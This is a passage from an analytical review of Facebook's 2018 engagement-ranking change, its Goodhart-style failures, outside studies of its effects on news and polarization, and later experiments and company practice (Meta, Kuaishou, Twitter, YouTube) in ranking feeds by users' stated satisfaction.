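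Much of the evidence also reaches readers through short summaries. The published figures for satisfaction and wellbeing omit margins of error, the size of the holdout and the exact questions. Journalists working from the same files sometimes disagree, for example about how many points an RSVP was worth. Metz traces a passage comparing outrage to fast food to a memo of November 2018, while Stars and Stripes appears to place it in the report on European parties five months later. Neither discrepancy affects the main story, but both are reasons not to rely heavily on a single number or date.

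### Poor measure, Goodhart failure or business decision

MSI meets two of the three conditions for a Goodhart failure. First, Facebook optimized it by making it a goal for product teams, using it to rank posts and, by 2020, requiring proposed changes to pass a test based on it. Second, general wellbeing, an independent measure of the target, did not improve when interactions and daily use did.

Of the conditions for Goodhart's law, the doubtful one is that MSI tracked wellbeing before Facebook optimized for it. Burke and Kraut had linked wellbeing to comments from close friends, but MSI also gave points for arguments between strangers and for reshares. Neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz mention any check of the whole score against wellbeing before launch. For general wellbeing, the most likely explanation is that MSI was a poor proxy from the start. It may also have mattered that ranking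 changes rarely affect wellbeing much.

Goodhart's law is a better explanation for a narrower target, such as comments on public posts. Comments may once have been a reasonable sign that a post was worth discussing. Once they brought more reach, publishers and political parties had a reason to provoke them, and some told Facebook that they were doing so. This is an adversarial effect. To test for a Goodhart failure, Facebook could have taken interactions with the same MSI score from before and after the change and asked the users involved how meaningful each had been. Lower ratings after the change would indicate a Goodhart failure, while equally low ratings in both periods would indicate that the measure was poor to begin with. Facebook had a survey about individual comments, which it used to evaluate later versions of MSI, but the published accounts don't include this comparison.

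Business goals explain why the problems lasted better than they explain why the problems began. Zuckerberg's condition is hard to classify because he reportedly stated it in terms of MSI. If he still thought of MSI as a measure of wellbeing, he was defending a proxy despite evidence that it had failed. If he thought of it as a measure of engagement, he was putting the business first. The second interpretation fits better with the ranking team's decision in early 2019 to turn to other ways of ranking public content because MSI had stopped increasing visits.

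## Outside studies of the 2018 change

Researchers outside the company compared Facebook before and after the January 2018 update. Unlike Facebook's holdout, this comparison includes the publishers' response. The main difficulty is separating the update's effects from those of everything else that changed in 2018, such as the campaign for the American midterm elections that November.

### Like-minded networks and news sharing

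The new ranking favoured interactions between close friends, who tend to share political views, so news may have begun to spread more among people who agree. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* estimates how this affected the news people shared. Comparing users with and without like-minded friends would not isolate the effect, because partisan people also choose like-minded friends.

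Meta, Facebook's parent company, gives approved researchers counts of how often five groups of users, from very liberal to very conservative, saw and shared each widely shared link. Shaw, of the London School of Economics, uses these counts to estimate how much a share by one group raises another group's views of the same article the following month. A sharper drop in this effect as the groups get further apart politically indicates a more like-minded network. Comparing shares and views within a single month would be misleading, because people have to see an article before they can share it.

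By this measure, like-mindedness jumped in January 2018 and stayed high. Shaw says it roughly doubled, but the estimates are in logarithms and imply a rise to between 2.4 and 3.5 times the earlier level, depending on the measure of political distance.

Shaw then uses the update as an instrument, which in statistics means something that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome in no other way. With one update and nine months of data on each side, the estimate comes down to a ratio of two logarithmic changes:

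effect of like-mindedness = change in outcome / change in like-mindedness

| Outcome | Change for each 1% rise in like-mindedness | Implied change after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement gap in favour of unreliable news | 0.41% | about 60% |
| Divisiveness of the average shared article | 0.05% | about 6% |
| Partisan engagement (sharing news from one's own side) | 0.46% | about 70% |

The last column applies each estimate to the full increase in like-mindedness, a factor of about 3.2 on the measure Shaw uses here.

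The result about unreliable news comes from 35 large outlets. In the year after the update, articles from the less reliable outlets got about 23% more shares than in the year before, while articles from the more reliable ones got about 20% fewer. The outlets' web traffic and the number of Google searches for them did not diverge this way, so the cause probably lay on Facebook. The three lowest-rated outlets were an exception. Their articles got fewer shares, probably because Facebook had begun at about the same time to demote sources that users distrusted.

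Here, "reliable" mostly means trusted, because nearly all the ratings come from a 2017 survey of the American public. For example, BuzzFeed scores 0.04 out of 1, below the conspiracy site Infowars at 0.11. The divisiveness scores are even rougher. A language model rated a sample of headlines from 1 to 10, and a second model learned to imitate its ratings. A headline quoting scientists on record-low ice in the Bering Sea got an 8. Shaw advises more caution about the divisiveness result than about the other two.

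### Whether like-mindedness was the cause

The update is a valid instrument only if it changed news sharing through like-mindedness alone. That is doubtful, because at about the same time Facebook also gave comments and reshares more weight and showed fewer posts from publishers. On the logarithmic scale, the gap in favour of unreliable news grew by about 0.48 and like-mindedness by 1.17. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an effect of 0.41, which is correct only if like-mindedness caused all of the growth in the gap. If half of the 0.48 came from the new weights, the true effect of like-mindedness would be about 0.2.

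The new weights may also have distorted the measure of like-mindedness. Suppose each share by a conservative used to bring 10 later views from conservatives and 6 from liberals, and the update doubled the reach of every share. The figures would become 20 and 12. The mix of viewers would be the same, but the difference between the groups would grow from 4 views to 8. Shaw's measure depends on the size of that difference, so measured like-mindedness would double.

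Shaw also finds that the news people saw did not become more like-minded after the update. Shaw attributes this to people seeing fewer posts from publishers they had chosen to follow and mostly agreed with. In Shaw's account, users shared more partisan news because they expected a friendlier audience. That is possible, but some of the apparent rise in partisanship could be a general rise in sharing, because the measure of partisan sharing also depends on differences in numbers of shares, and users became more likely to share what they saw from nearly every outlet.

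These objections matter more for choosing a remedy than for judging whether the update as a whole worsened the mix of news. The shift from more trusted to less trusted outlets appears in the data regardless of its cause, and its timing and its absence off Facebook both suggest that the update caused it. But the right remedy depends on which part of the update was responsible. Facebook should have changed the multipliers for distant relationships if like-mindedness was to blame, or the weights on comments and reshares if those were.

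### The supply of political posts

Politics also took up a larger share of what Facebook pages published. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) asked 1,115 American users for lists of the public pages and groups they followed. They collected the 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 in a random tenth of these pages and groups, and used a language model to classify the posts as political or non-political.

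To estimate the update's effect, the researchers fitted a time-series model to data from before it and projected the earlier trend and seasonal pattern forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figures and the projection. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected over the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. The number of political posts differed from the projection by less than 1%.

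The percentages are relative. Political posts made up about 18% of users' potential exposure over the whole period. If the projection for 2018 was also 18%, a 15.5% increase would bring the share to 20.8%. With the number of political posts unchanged, non-political posts must have fallen by about 16%.

Zaman and colleagues write that the update "filtered out" non-political posts, but their data can't show this because they cover what the followed pages published, whether or not it reached anyone's feed. A lower ranking doesn't remove a post from its page, so if non-political posts became scarcer in these data, pages must have published fewer of them. Perhaps the owners of recipe and hobby pages lost interest when their reach fell. That would make public content more political even if no one wrote angrier posts.

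The political share of actual feeds could even have fallen. For example, if posts from pages fell from 50% to 40% of a user's feed while the political share of those posts rose from 18% to 20.8%, political posts from pages would have fallen from 9% to 8.3% of the feed. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured potential exposure, not what people saw. They cite Meta's reports, in which followed sources accounted for only 30 to 40% of feed views in 2021 and 2022.

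The four-year figure is also harder to attribute to the update than the one-year figure, because the longer period includes a pandemic, a presidential election and further ranking changes. The same method links Facebook's 2016 "friends and family" update to a 9.1% rise in the political share after four years, but to no significant change in the first two years. The later part of that period came after the 2018 update, so the two estimates may partly count the same change.

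### News quality and political division

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) used the same Meta data as Shaw but covered 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. The researchers did not put the date of Facebook's ranking change into their statistical model, but used the model to estimate when engagement changed direction. They found that engagement fell through 2017, rose from early 2018, and fell again from early 2020.

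They also tracked the gap in average political slant between the sites conservatives clicked on and the sites liberals clicked on. The gap widened moderately around the 2018 update, then gradually narrowed. The share of clicks going to low-quality sites ranged from about 20% to 30% over the four years. It dropped suddenly around March 2018 and then rebounded.

The drop need not contradict Shaw's finding that unreliable outlets gained. It came largely from one cluster of low-quality sites that almost disappeared from the data, and Shaw's three lowest-rated outlets similarly declined. The two studies also use different ratings, and people may click on one kind of article and share another.

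The events of 2020 are harder to attribute to the 2018 weights. Facebook appears to have reduced the weight on reshares early that year, and engagement fell, but the political gap and the low-quality share rose more sharply than in 2018. Fraxanet and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Strongly partisan users comment far more per view than moderates, but share only slightly more. A higher weight on comments in 2018 would have favoured the posts that partisans react to, and cutting the weight on reshares in 2020 would have increased the relative weight of comments. The explanation fits both years, but the pandemic reached the United States at about the time of the second change, and Fraxanet and colleagues do not claim that the ranking caused either shift.

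Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2022) used survey data from Italy to study people's political views instead of their clicks. They found that political polarization and ideological extremism increased after the update. Such an increase is closer to a harm to people than a change in which links they share. However, Italy held a general election in March 2018, only weeks after the update, and a heated campaign could also have increased polarization.

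### Slow effects and rival explanations

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, compared Facebook posts by local branches of the Republican and Democratic parties. In the first half of 2019, users shared the Republican branches' posts 1,684,586 times, about twice as often as the Democratic ones, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). The Democratic branches posted more often. The researchers found no similar jump on Twitter.

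The Republican advantage appeared only in the autumn of 2018, more than half a year after the update, and Reuning and colleagues say only that it "seems possible" that the ranking was responsible. Meta called the idea "implausible" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022), saying that the update had reduced public content, including posts by parties, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election. A general reduction should have affected both parties, so it doesn't explain why one gained an advantage. The election is a better objection, and the comparison with Twitter rebuts it only if the campaign would have stirred up local Republicans' followers equally on both sites.

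The effect would be delayed if publishers and parties needed time to learn what the new ranking rewarded. BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that same autumn, and the outlets in Shaw's study also diverged gradually. But the longer an effect takes to appear, the more other events could have caused it.

*Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) compared the visits that 136 news sites received from Facebook and from Twitter, and found no detectable effect of the friends-and-family update. The data end in March 2018, two months after the update, which leaves less room for rival explanations but means the study would miss slow effects. The best estimate is a fall of 4%, with a 95% range from a fall of 19% to a rise of 14%, so the study could have missed a moderate effect even within those two months.

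Chiou and Tucker had more success studying Facebook's December 2017 decision to demote posts that ask people to like, share or vote. Visits from Facebook fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter, although the evidence for that average is weak. The newest sites lost the most. Sites that were good at attracting traffic from search engines seem to have recovered within a month. Chiou and Tucker suggest that these sites replaced the penalized tactics with others that worked as well, or found new ways to game the feed.

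### From news to wellbeing

Chiou and Tucker also come closest to measuring users' experience. They counted how often people ended an online session while on Facebook, and treated a drop in these logoffs as a sign that people liked the feed better. Logoffs fell by about 20% relative to Twitter after the December change and barely changed after the friends-and-family update. The analysis has only 12 observations, one for each site in each of six months. Fewer logoffs could also mean people visited less often or found it harder to stop scrolling, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content.

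None of these researchers asked users how satisfied they were with their lives or how close they felt to their friends. Shaw concludes that the update reduced welfare, but measures welfare only by how well informed people are, and concedes that this may leave out the benefits of more meaningful interactions. A woman who sees more unreliable news but hears more often from her sister could be better off overall.

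Nearly all of this research leaves out exchanges between friends and family, where any benefit of the update would mainly have appeared. Outside researchers couldn't see those exchanges. They could study links to news sites, public pages and party accounts, where publishers and politicians had the most to gain from provoking comments. Their evidence therefore supports the complaint that the new ranking changed public content and the incentives to produce it, but it can't show whether friends grew closer. The most direct evidence on wellbeing is still Facebook's own survey of 100,000 people, which found no difference.

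## Randomized tests of feeds ranked by what users say they value

Facebook's 2018 formula inferred what people valued from what they did, but a platform can also ask people and rank by their answers. Companies and researchers have since tried this and related ideas, often by assigning some users at random to the new feed. Random assignment removes the main difficulty with studies of the 2018 formula, because an election or a pandemic affects both groups alike.

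### Predicting interest on Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described a new way of ranking Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day Facebook asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and weight them to correct for differences between people who reply and people who don't. They train a small model on these answers to predict the probability that a user would call a video a good match. The model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the user will do. The ranking formula gives a modest boost to videos with a high probability and demotes those with a low one.

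Meta first checked the predictions against survey answers:

| | Old rule of thumb | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct (accuracy) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that users called matches (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Actual matches that the method found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that users called about 39% of the videos a match. Someone who predicted "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, so the old rule was easy to beat. The new model still looks fairly good. Its yes-or-no predictions correlate with users' answers at about 0.41, compared with about 0.14 for the old rule and the 0.2 that one platform reported to Cunningham and colleagues as typical.

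Meta then ran a live experiment with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If the 5.4% rise is relative to a baseline of 39%, about two more videos per hundred matched the viewer's interests.

Meta designed the feed to raise these ratings, so the improvement mainly shows that the predictions work in live use. It isn't independent evidence that users are better off.

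How well a video matches someone's interests is also a poor measure of wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be fine for many people but harm someone with an eating disorder. That person could truthfully give such videos a 5, and the model would then show her more of them. Meta's account doesn't include a measure of wellbeing, margins of error or the length of the test. Since engagement rose along with the ratings, the test also doesn't show what Meta would do if improving ratings reduced engagement.

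Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains its main ranking model on survey answers as they arrive. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that users respond to fewer than 2% of these questions. The company therefore gets at most one answer for every 10,000 views. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing so few answers, the engineers give the survey its own small set of parameters inside the model. They also add a training step that makes the main ranking match the answers more closely.

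Li and colleagues report that satisfaction improved consistently in live tests, but their case that the survey question measures satisfaction is less convincing. They show that satisfied users behaved more positively towards the video than usual, but they introduced the survey because behaviour is an unreliable sign of satisfaction. The app also asks the question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it.

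### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta's researchers have also compared survey questions with one another. For *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users in 18 countries three questions about videos and collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. Users said whether the video was worth their time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this".

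The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model using each user's past behaviour was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised its accuracy to 83.0%. Adding the answer about interests raised it only to 78.2%, which is not a significant gain, and adding the "worth your time" answer made no difference.

Bakhshi and colleagues judged the questions by next-day return, which favors a question about returning, so their results don't show that this question is the best measure of value. Someone trying to cut down on videos might truthfully answer that this one was a waste of time and that they will very likely be back tomorrow. A company that chooses its questions this way will tend to pick the ones that agree with retention, and high answers are then weak evidence that people are glad to have returned.

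In the live test, the feed boosted videos when the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, demoted them when it was below 0.38, and left the rest alone. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. Reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. These declines are more encouraging than the extra sessions, although the model's inputs included negative feedback. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that their results do not establish effects on users' long-run value.

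Meta nevertheless reports that ranking by interest improved retention. Both findings could be right, since a user's answer about one video may say little about whether they return the next day, even if changing every recommendation affects retention. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Meta's two reports now provide some, but mainly for short periods.

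### Outcomes the model was not trained to predict

Some of Facebook's older, less ambitious internal tests are more informative about users' interests because they measured outcomes other than the one engineers had trained the model to predict. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook had not asked users to judge accuracy, so their answers seem to reflect something about quality as well as passing taste.

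In 2022 Facebook tried a model of what people dislike. It learned from light negative feedback, such as a tap on the X in the corner of a post, and the feed used its predictions in ranking. Several survey measures improved compared with a control group:

- "worth your time" by 3.3%;
- "helps to understand political issues" by 3.9%;
- "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%.

Viral inflammatory content also became 8 to 10% less common. Tapping an X is a deliberate way for someone to say they don't want a post, though it isn't a survey answer. Because the engineers trained the model on taps rather than on survey answers, the improvement in survey answers is stronger evidence than Meta's interest ratings.

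All of these outcomes concern posts or political discussion, however, and a better post need not make for a better life. Instagram's test of hiding like counts had the same limit, since it slightly reduced negative comparison without improving general wellbeing. (Hiding likes changes what a post displays and leaves the ranking alone.)

A stated preference can also depend on how a company asks. According to an internal Meta document from 2021 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When Instagram hid the counts by default, 35% of people left them hidden. An engineer could report either figure as the share of users who prefer not to see likes, but most of the difference probably comes from people who had no strong view or never opened the settings.

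### Stated preferences on Twitter

Ranking a feed by what users say they want can also have effects they did not ask for. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for such effects among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

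Overall, users rated the tweets that Twitter had selected only 0.06 SD higher than the most recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the most recent political tweets. Twitter's selection contained more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility between political camps (0.24 SD), and it made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). It also made readers slightly happier (0.12 SD), which is some evidence against the idea that engagement ranking only makes people feel worse.

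The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own selection. But almost all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

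A person might well be more satisfied with such a feed but know less about what their opponents think, and a platform that tracked only stated preferences would record this as an improvement. Part of the problem looks fairly easy to reduce. Many tweets tied because they were scored 1, 0 or −1, and when Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, hostile tweets became much rarer. Readers also no longer saw a larger share of tweets from their own side.

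Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show how people would behave or feel after a month with it. Its pool had only twenty tweets, and Twitter had chosen about half of them for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil posts by opponents that readers would have welcomed. The simulation also ranked tweets by people's actual answers, an advantage no platform has. If a platform's predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with those answers, ranking by the predictions would bring only about a fifth of the improvement in answers.

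### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The longest live test did not rank by stated preferences at all, but it measured polarization, wellbeing, experiences and time spent in the same people. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They chose two of the five ranking algorithms themselves and found the other three through a competition:

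- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved insults, moral outrage and similar material down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political content with posts in which, for example, liberals took typically conservative positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
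- **Add News** inserted news on subjects the user followed, from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

The researchers assigned 9,386 people to one of these algorithms or to an unchanged feed. The table gives the average effect of all five:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility towards the other party relative to one's own | Fell by 0.027 SD |
| Trust in people generally | Rose by 1.7 points out of 100 |
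| Experiences on social media | Worsened by 0.038 SD |
| General wellbeing | No detectable effect |
| Knowledge of the news | No detectable effect |
| Time on Facebook | Fell by 0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | Fell by 0.2 minutes a day |
| Time on X | Rose by 0.32 minutes a day |

The first result is a 1.5-point narrowing, on a 100-point scale, of the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party. That gap has been growing in the United States by about 0.6 points a year, so Stray and colleagues compare the effect to undoing two and a half years of polarization. People became warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own.

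Social experiences, by contrast, got worse. The researchers measured them with four questions about the previous two weeks, taken from an existing index of good and bad experiences on social media. They had planned to report meaningful connections separately from other experiences but later combined the two. The combined figure therefore doesn't show whether people felt less connected or just saw more posts that annoyed them, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company that aims to connect people.

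"Add News" reduced polarization the most, by 0.044 SD, but also had the largest reported decline in experiences, 0.068 SD. A company that chose among the five by polarization alone would have picked one that users found noticeably worse. But "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization almost as much (0.042 SD) without a significant decline in experiences.

The evidence for the harm, a decline in experiences, is in one way stronger than the evidence for the benefit, a reduction in polarization. The decline passed a 1% significance test, and the reduction passed a 5% test. Stray and colleagues named ten outcomes in advance. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed the 5% test. But all five algorithms seemed to reduce polarization, and two earlier experiments found shifts of 0.96 and 2.1 points on the same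 scale.

To measure wellbeing, the researchers asked how often people had felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their daily lives interesting. The study detected changes of 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations in other indexes, so it would probably have detected a much larger average change in wellbeing. The extension also showed each participant one question a week inside their feeds. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, reports that these results were all null too.

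Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could reduce polarization more than their extension did, partly because it didn't work on phones. By the same reasoning, a platform could also worsen people's experiences more. To join the study, people had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. If the extension changed 30% of what someone saw, and effects grow in proportion, changing everything would reduce polarization by 0.09 SD and worsen experiences by about 0.13 SD.

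### Feeds built from people's own values

The algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reflected researchers' ideas of good content, but several smaller studies used the ideas of the users themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues used a psychological theory that divides human values into 19 kinds, such as caring, achievement and independent thought. A language model labelled the values in each post, and the system ranked each person's own X feed by the weights they gave those values. The weights came from a questionnaire in one experiment (141 people) and from controls that users adjusted in the other (250 people).

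Across 188 feeds, the rank correlation between the new order and X's own averaged 0.06, so the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time, close to chance. Participants could tell which of two unlabelled feeds followed their values, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. Recognition is a sensible first test, because if people can't recognize their own feed, it probably doesn't follow their instructions. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not test whether using the feed over time benefited anyone.

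People may also need help to say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed for Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. A chatbot then interviewed some of them about choices they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description, and 23% were neutral. In a comparison group that received similar instructions but no interview, preferences split almost evenly.

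Both feeds in that comparison followed the same person's stated wishes. A company that trained on the first description would have optimized for wishes that many people revised after a short conversation, before any optimization could distort them. A single judgment about a sample of posts can't show whether the second description would last longer than the first.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources. When these participants arranged a news feed for an imaginary person, they rated it as better and more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. However, they were judging their own work, and the researchers had screened out four people whose behaviour already matched their stated preferences.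 The interviews are more useful for showing that participants wanted accuracy and diversity but still kept some posts simply because the imaginary reader would enjoy them.

### Too few feeds for creators to notice

Nearly all of these tests were too short to show how people adjust to a new feed. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users' time on the site had fallen by 3% after 10 days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In the longer test of 2020, time on the site was 20% lower on average over three months. The two feeds may have differed, but the comparison suggests that a two-week test can miss most of an effect. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust, and their study allowed for this.

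Longer trials of the same size would still not show how creators might respond, because neither 9,386 people spread over three platforms nor 10 million Facebook users make up enough of the audience to change what is worth posting. None of these tests changed enough feeds for long enough to show whether creators would learn to make posts that get high survey ratings without the quality those ratings are meant to measure.

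Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how people would change what they write in response to the ranking. They expect the changes to be helpful, since journalists and politicians might write more constructively if platforms rewarded it. But their own experiment suggests that people might also game the ranking. They had planned to reward nuance, but dropped the software meant to detect it because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. On a platform that used this score for everyone, people could have gained reach by padding their comments.

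Surveys have some protection against this because a platform chooses at random whom to ask, so a publisher can't easily send its supporters to answer. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues note that people report or block posts strategically to influence what others see. But the feed ranks videos by predicted answers, which Meta's model bases partly on expected engagement. A creator who attracts the right kind of engagement could therefore raise a video's predicted match without improving the actual match. New answers would expose the error, and because Facebook collects them daily, it could retrain the model. To show whether the measure was deteriorating, Meta would need to publish how well predictions matched answers before launch and a year after it.

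*Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, a WIRED article by researchers who work with Meta, describes another trial that comes closer to testing stated preferences over time. In it, Facebook's feed responds to participants' own feedback for several months. But the experiment changes the feeds only of people who chose to join, so creators would again have little to respond to.

To include creators, a platform could assign whole countries or language communities to the new ranking, so that most of a local publisher's audience would see it. However, this would make the results less precise. Suppose a company changed the feed in 10 countries and left 10 others alone, and average wellbeing in each country also shifted by about 0.05 SD for unrelated reasons. The experiment could then reliably detect only effects of at least 0.06 to 0.07 SD, no matter how many people answered the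 survey, and ranking changes rarely have effects that large. Publishers with readers in both groups of countries would make the comparison even less clear. Such a trial would be better suited to narrower outcomes that change more readily, such as how often people say that a post was worth their time.

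## What other companies did with satisfaction and "time well spent" metrics

The randomized tests changed too few feeds for creators to respond, but some companies have adopted satisfaction or "time well spent" metrics for all their users. YouTube has ranked videos partly by predicted survey answers since about 2017. Elon Musk has said that X aims to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". Couchsurfing, a site where travellers find people to stay with for free, counted the good hours its members spent together.

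| | YouTube | X | Couchsurfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measured | Survey ratings of videos, and predictions of them | Time on the site; no known measure of regret | Good hours together, minus hours on the site |
| Level of the objective | Ranking and launch tests; its place among company goals is less clear | A company goal, according to Musk | A company goal |
| What happened | Satisfaction scores rose in the company's tests | Unknown | Unknown |
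| Who checked | The company; court documents offer glimpses | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody outside the company, as far as is known |

### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

YouTube's recommendations at first relied heavily on clicks. In 2021, YouTube gave the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon highlights and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long run.

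In 2013 YouTube also set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, according to *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026). Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure. Watch time can't reveal that problem, because an hour someone watches after midnight and regrets counts as much as an hour of piano lessons.

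### The "trashy" video test

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice president of engineering, report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but that by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. In its own account, which probably describes the same test, YouTube mentions only a 0.5% increase over two and a half months.

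As with Facebook's quality terms, a short launch test would probably have counted against the change. Neither account explains the recovery. Perhaps viewers came back more often once their homepages looked better, an effect that would take longer than three weeks to show.

The test is good evidence that a quality measure and a business goal can conflict at first and align later. It tells us nothing about satisfaction, because both accounts use watch time as the measure of success. It also doesn't show what YouTube would have done if watch time had stayed down.

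### From star ratings to "valued watchtime"

YouTube turned to surveys because watch time couldn't distinguish a good video from one that just filled time. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, had watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and realized that the company's data didn't record how much he liked it. According to a late-2017 report in Arab News, the company was surveying nearly 10% of its users. In one version, users rated a video from the past week as "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst".

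By 2021 YouTube was asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counting only the time they spent on videos they rated four or five as "valued watchtime". To check the model that predicted these ratings, the company withheld some real ratings from its training. This tested how accurately the model predicted ratings, but not whether a highly rated video had benefited the viewer.

YouTube has not published a full ranking formula, but an invented example shows how valued watchtime differs from watch time. Suppose a viewer would finish either of two videos. One lasts 20 minutes and has a 30% chance of a high rating, so its expected valued watchtime is 6 minutes. The other lasts 8 minutes and has a 90% chance, which gives 7.2 minutes. The second video therefore scores higher on valued watchtime, even though it is 12 minutes shorter.

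Padding a video can still raise its score. If the maker of the second video pads it to 16 minutes and its chance of a high rating falls to 50%, its expected valued watchtime rises to 8 minutes. The metric also doesn't subtract minutes that people regret, so an evening with 10 valued minutes and 110 wasted ones scores higher than an evening with 9 valued minutes and no waste.

Survey answers can also reflect viewers' loyalties or grievances instead of their opinion of the video. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report that loyal fans typically give their favourite stars glowing ratings and that hostile viewers sometimes coordinate negative ones. People angry about YouTube's policies disliked its 2018 year-in-review video in large numbers. Random sampling does little to prevent this when much of the audience shares the grievance.

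### How satisfaction enters YouTube's ranking now

YouTube's current help page, *Recommendations*, lists satisfaction surveys among the signals behind its recommendations, along with viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions, but gives no weights. Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, gave much the same list in an interview summarized in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*.

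The most precise public account comes from a group of mostly Google researchers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that YouTube launched first beside the video a person is watching, and later on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed. Its main objective is long-term user satisfaction. With a single objective, the system ranks each video by

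score = p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

Here p(click) is the chance that the viewer clicks on the video when they reach it in the list, and p(leave) is the chance that they abandon the list at that point. Lift is the predicted future satisfaction after a click minus the predicted future satisfaction if the viewer leaves. A video with a 10% chance of each and a lift of 4 scores 2. Another with a 4% chance of a click, a 1% chance of leaving and a lift of 3 scores 2.4, so it ranks higher even though viewers are less likely to click on it.

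The subtraction matters because someone who leaves the list may soon return through the homepage. When the researchers removed the subtraction by assigning no value to leaving, satisfaction from this list of recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the overall measure fell by 0.46%. The gain came from keeping people on the list who would have found something better elsewhere on YouTube.

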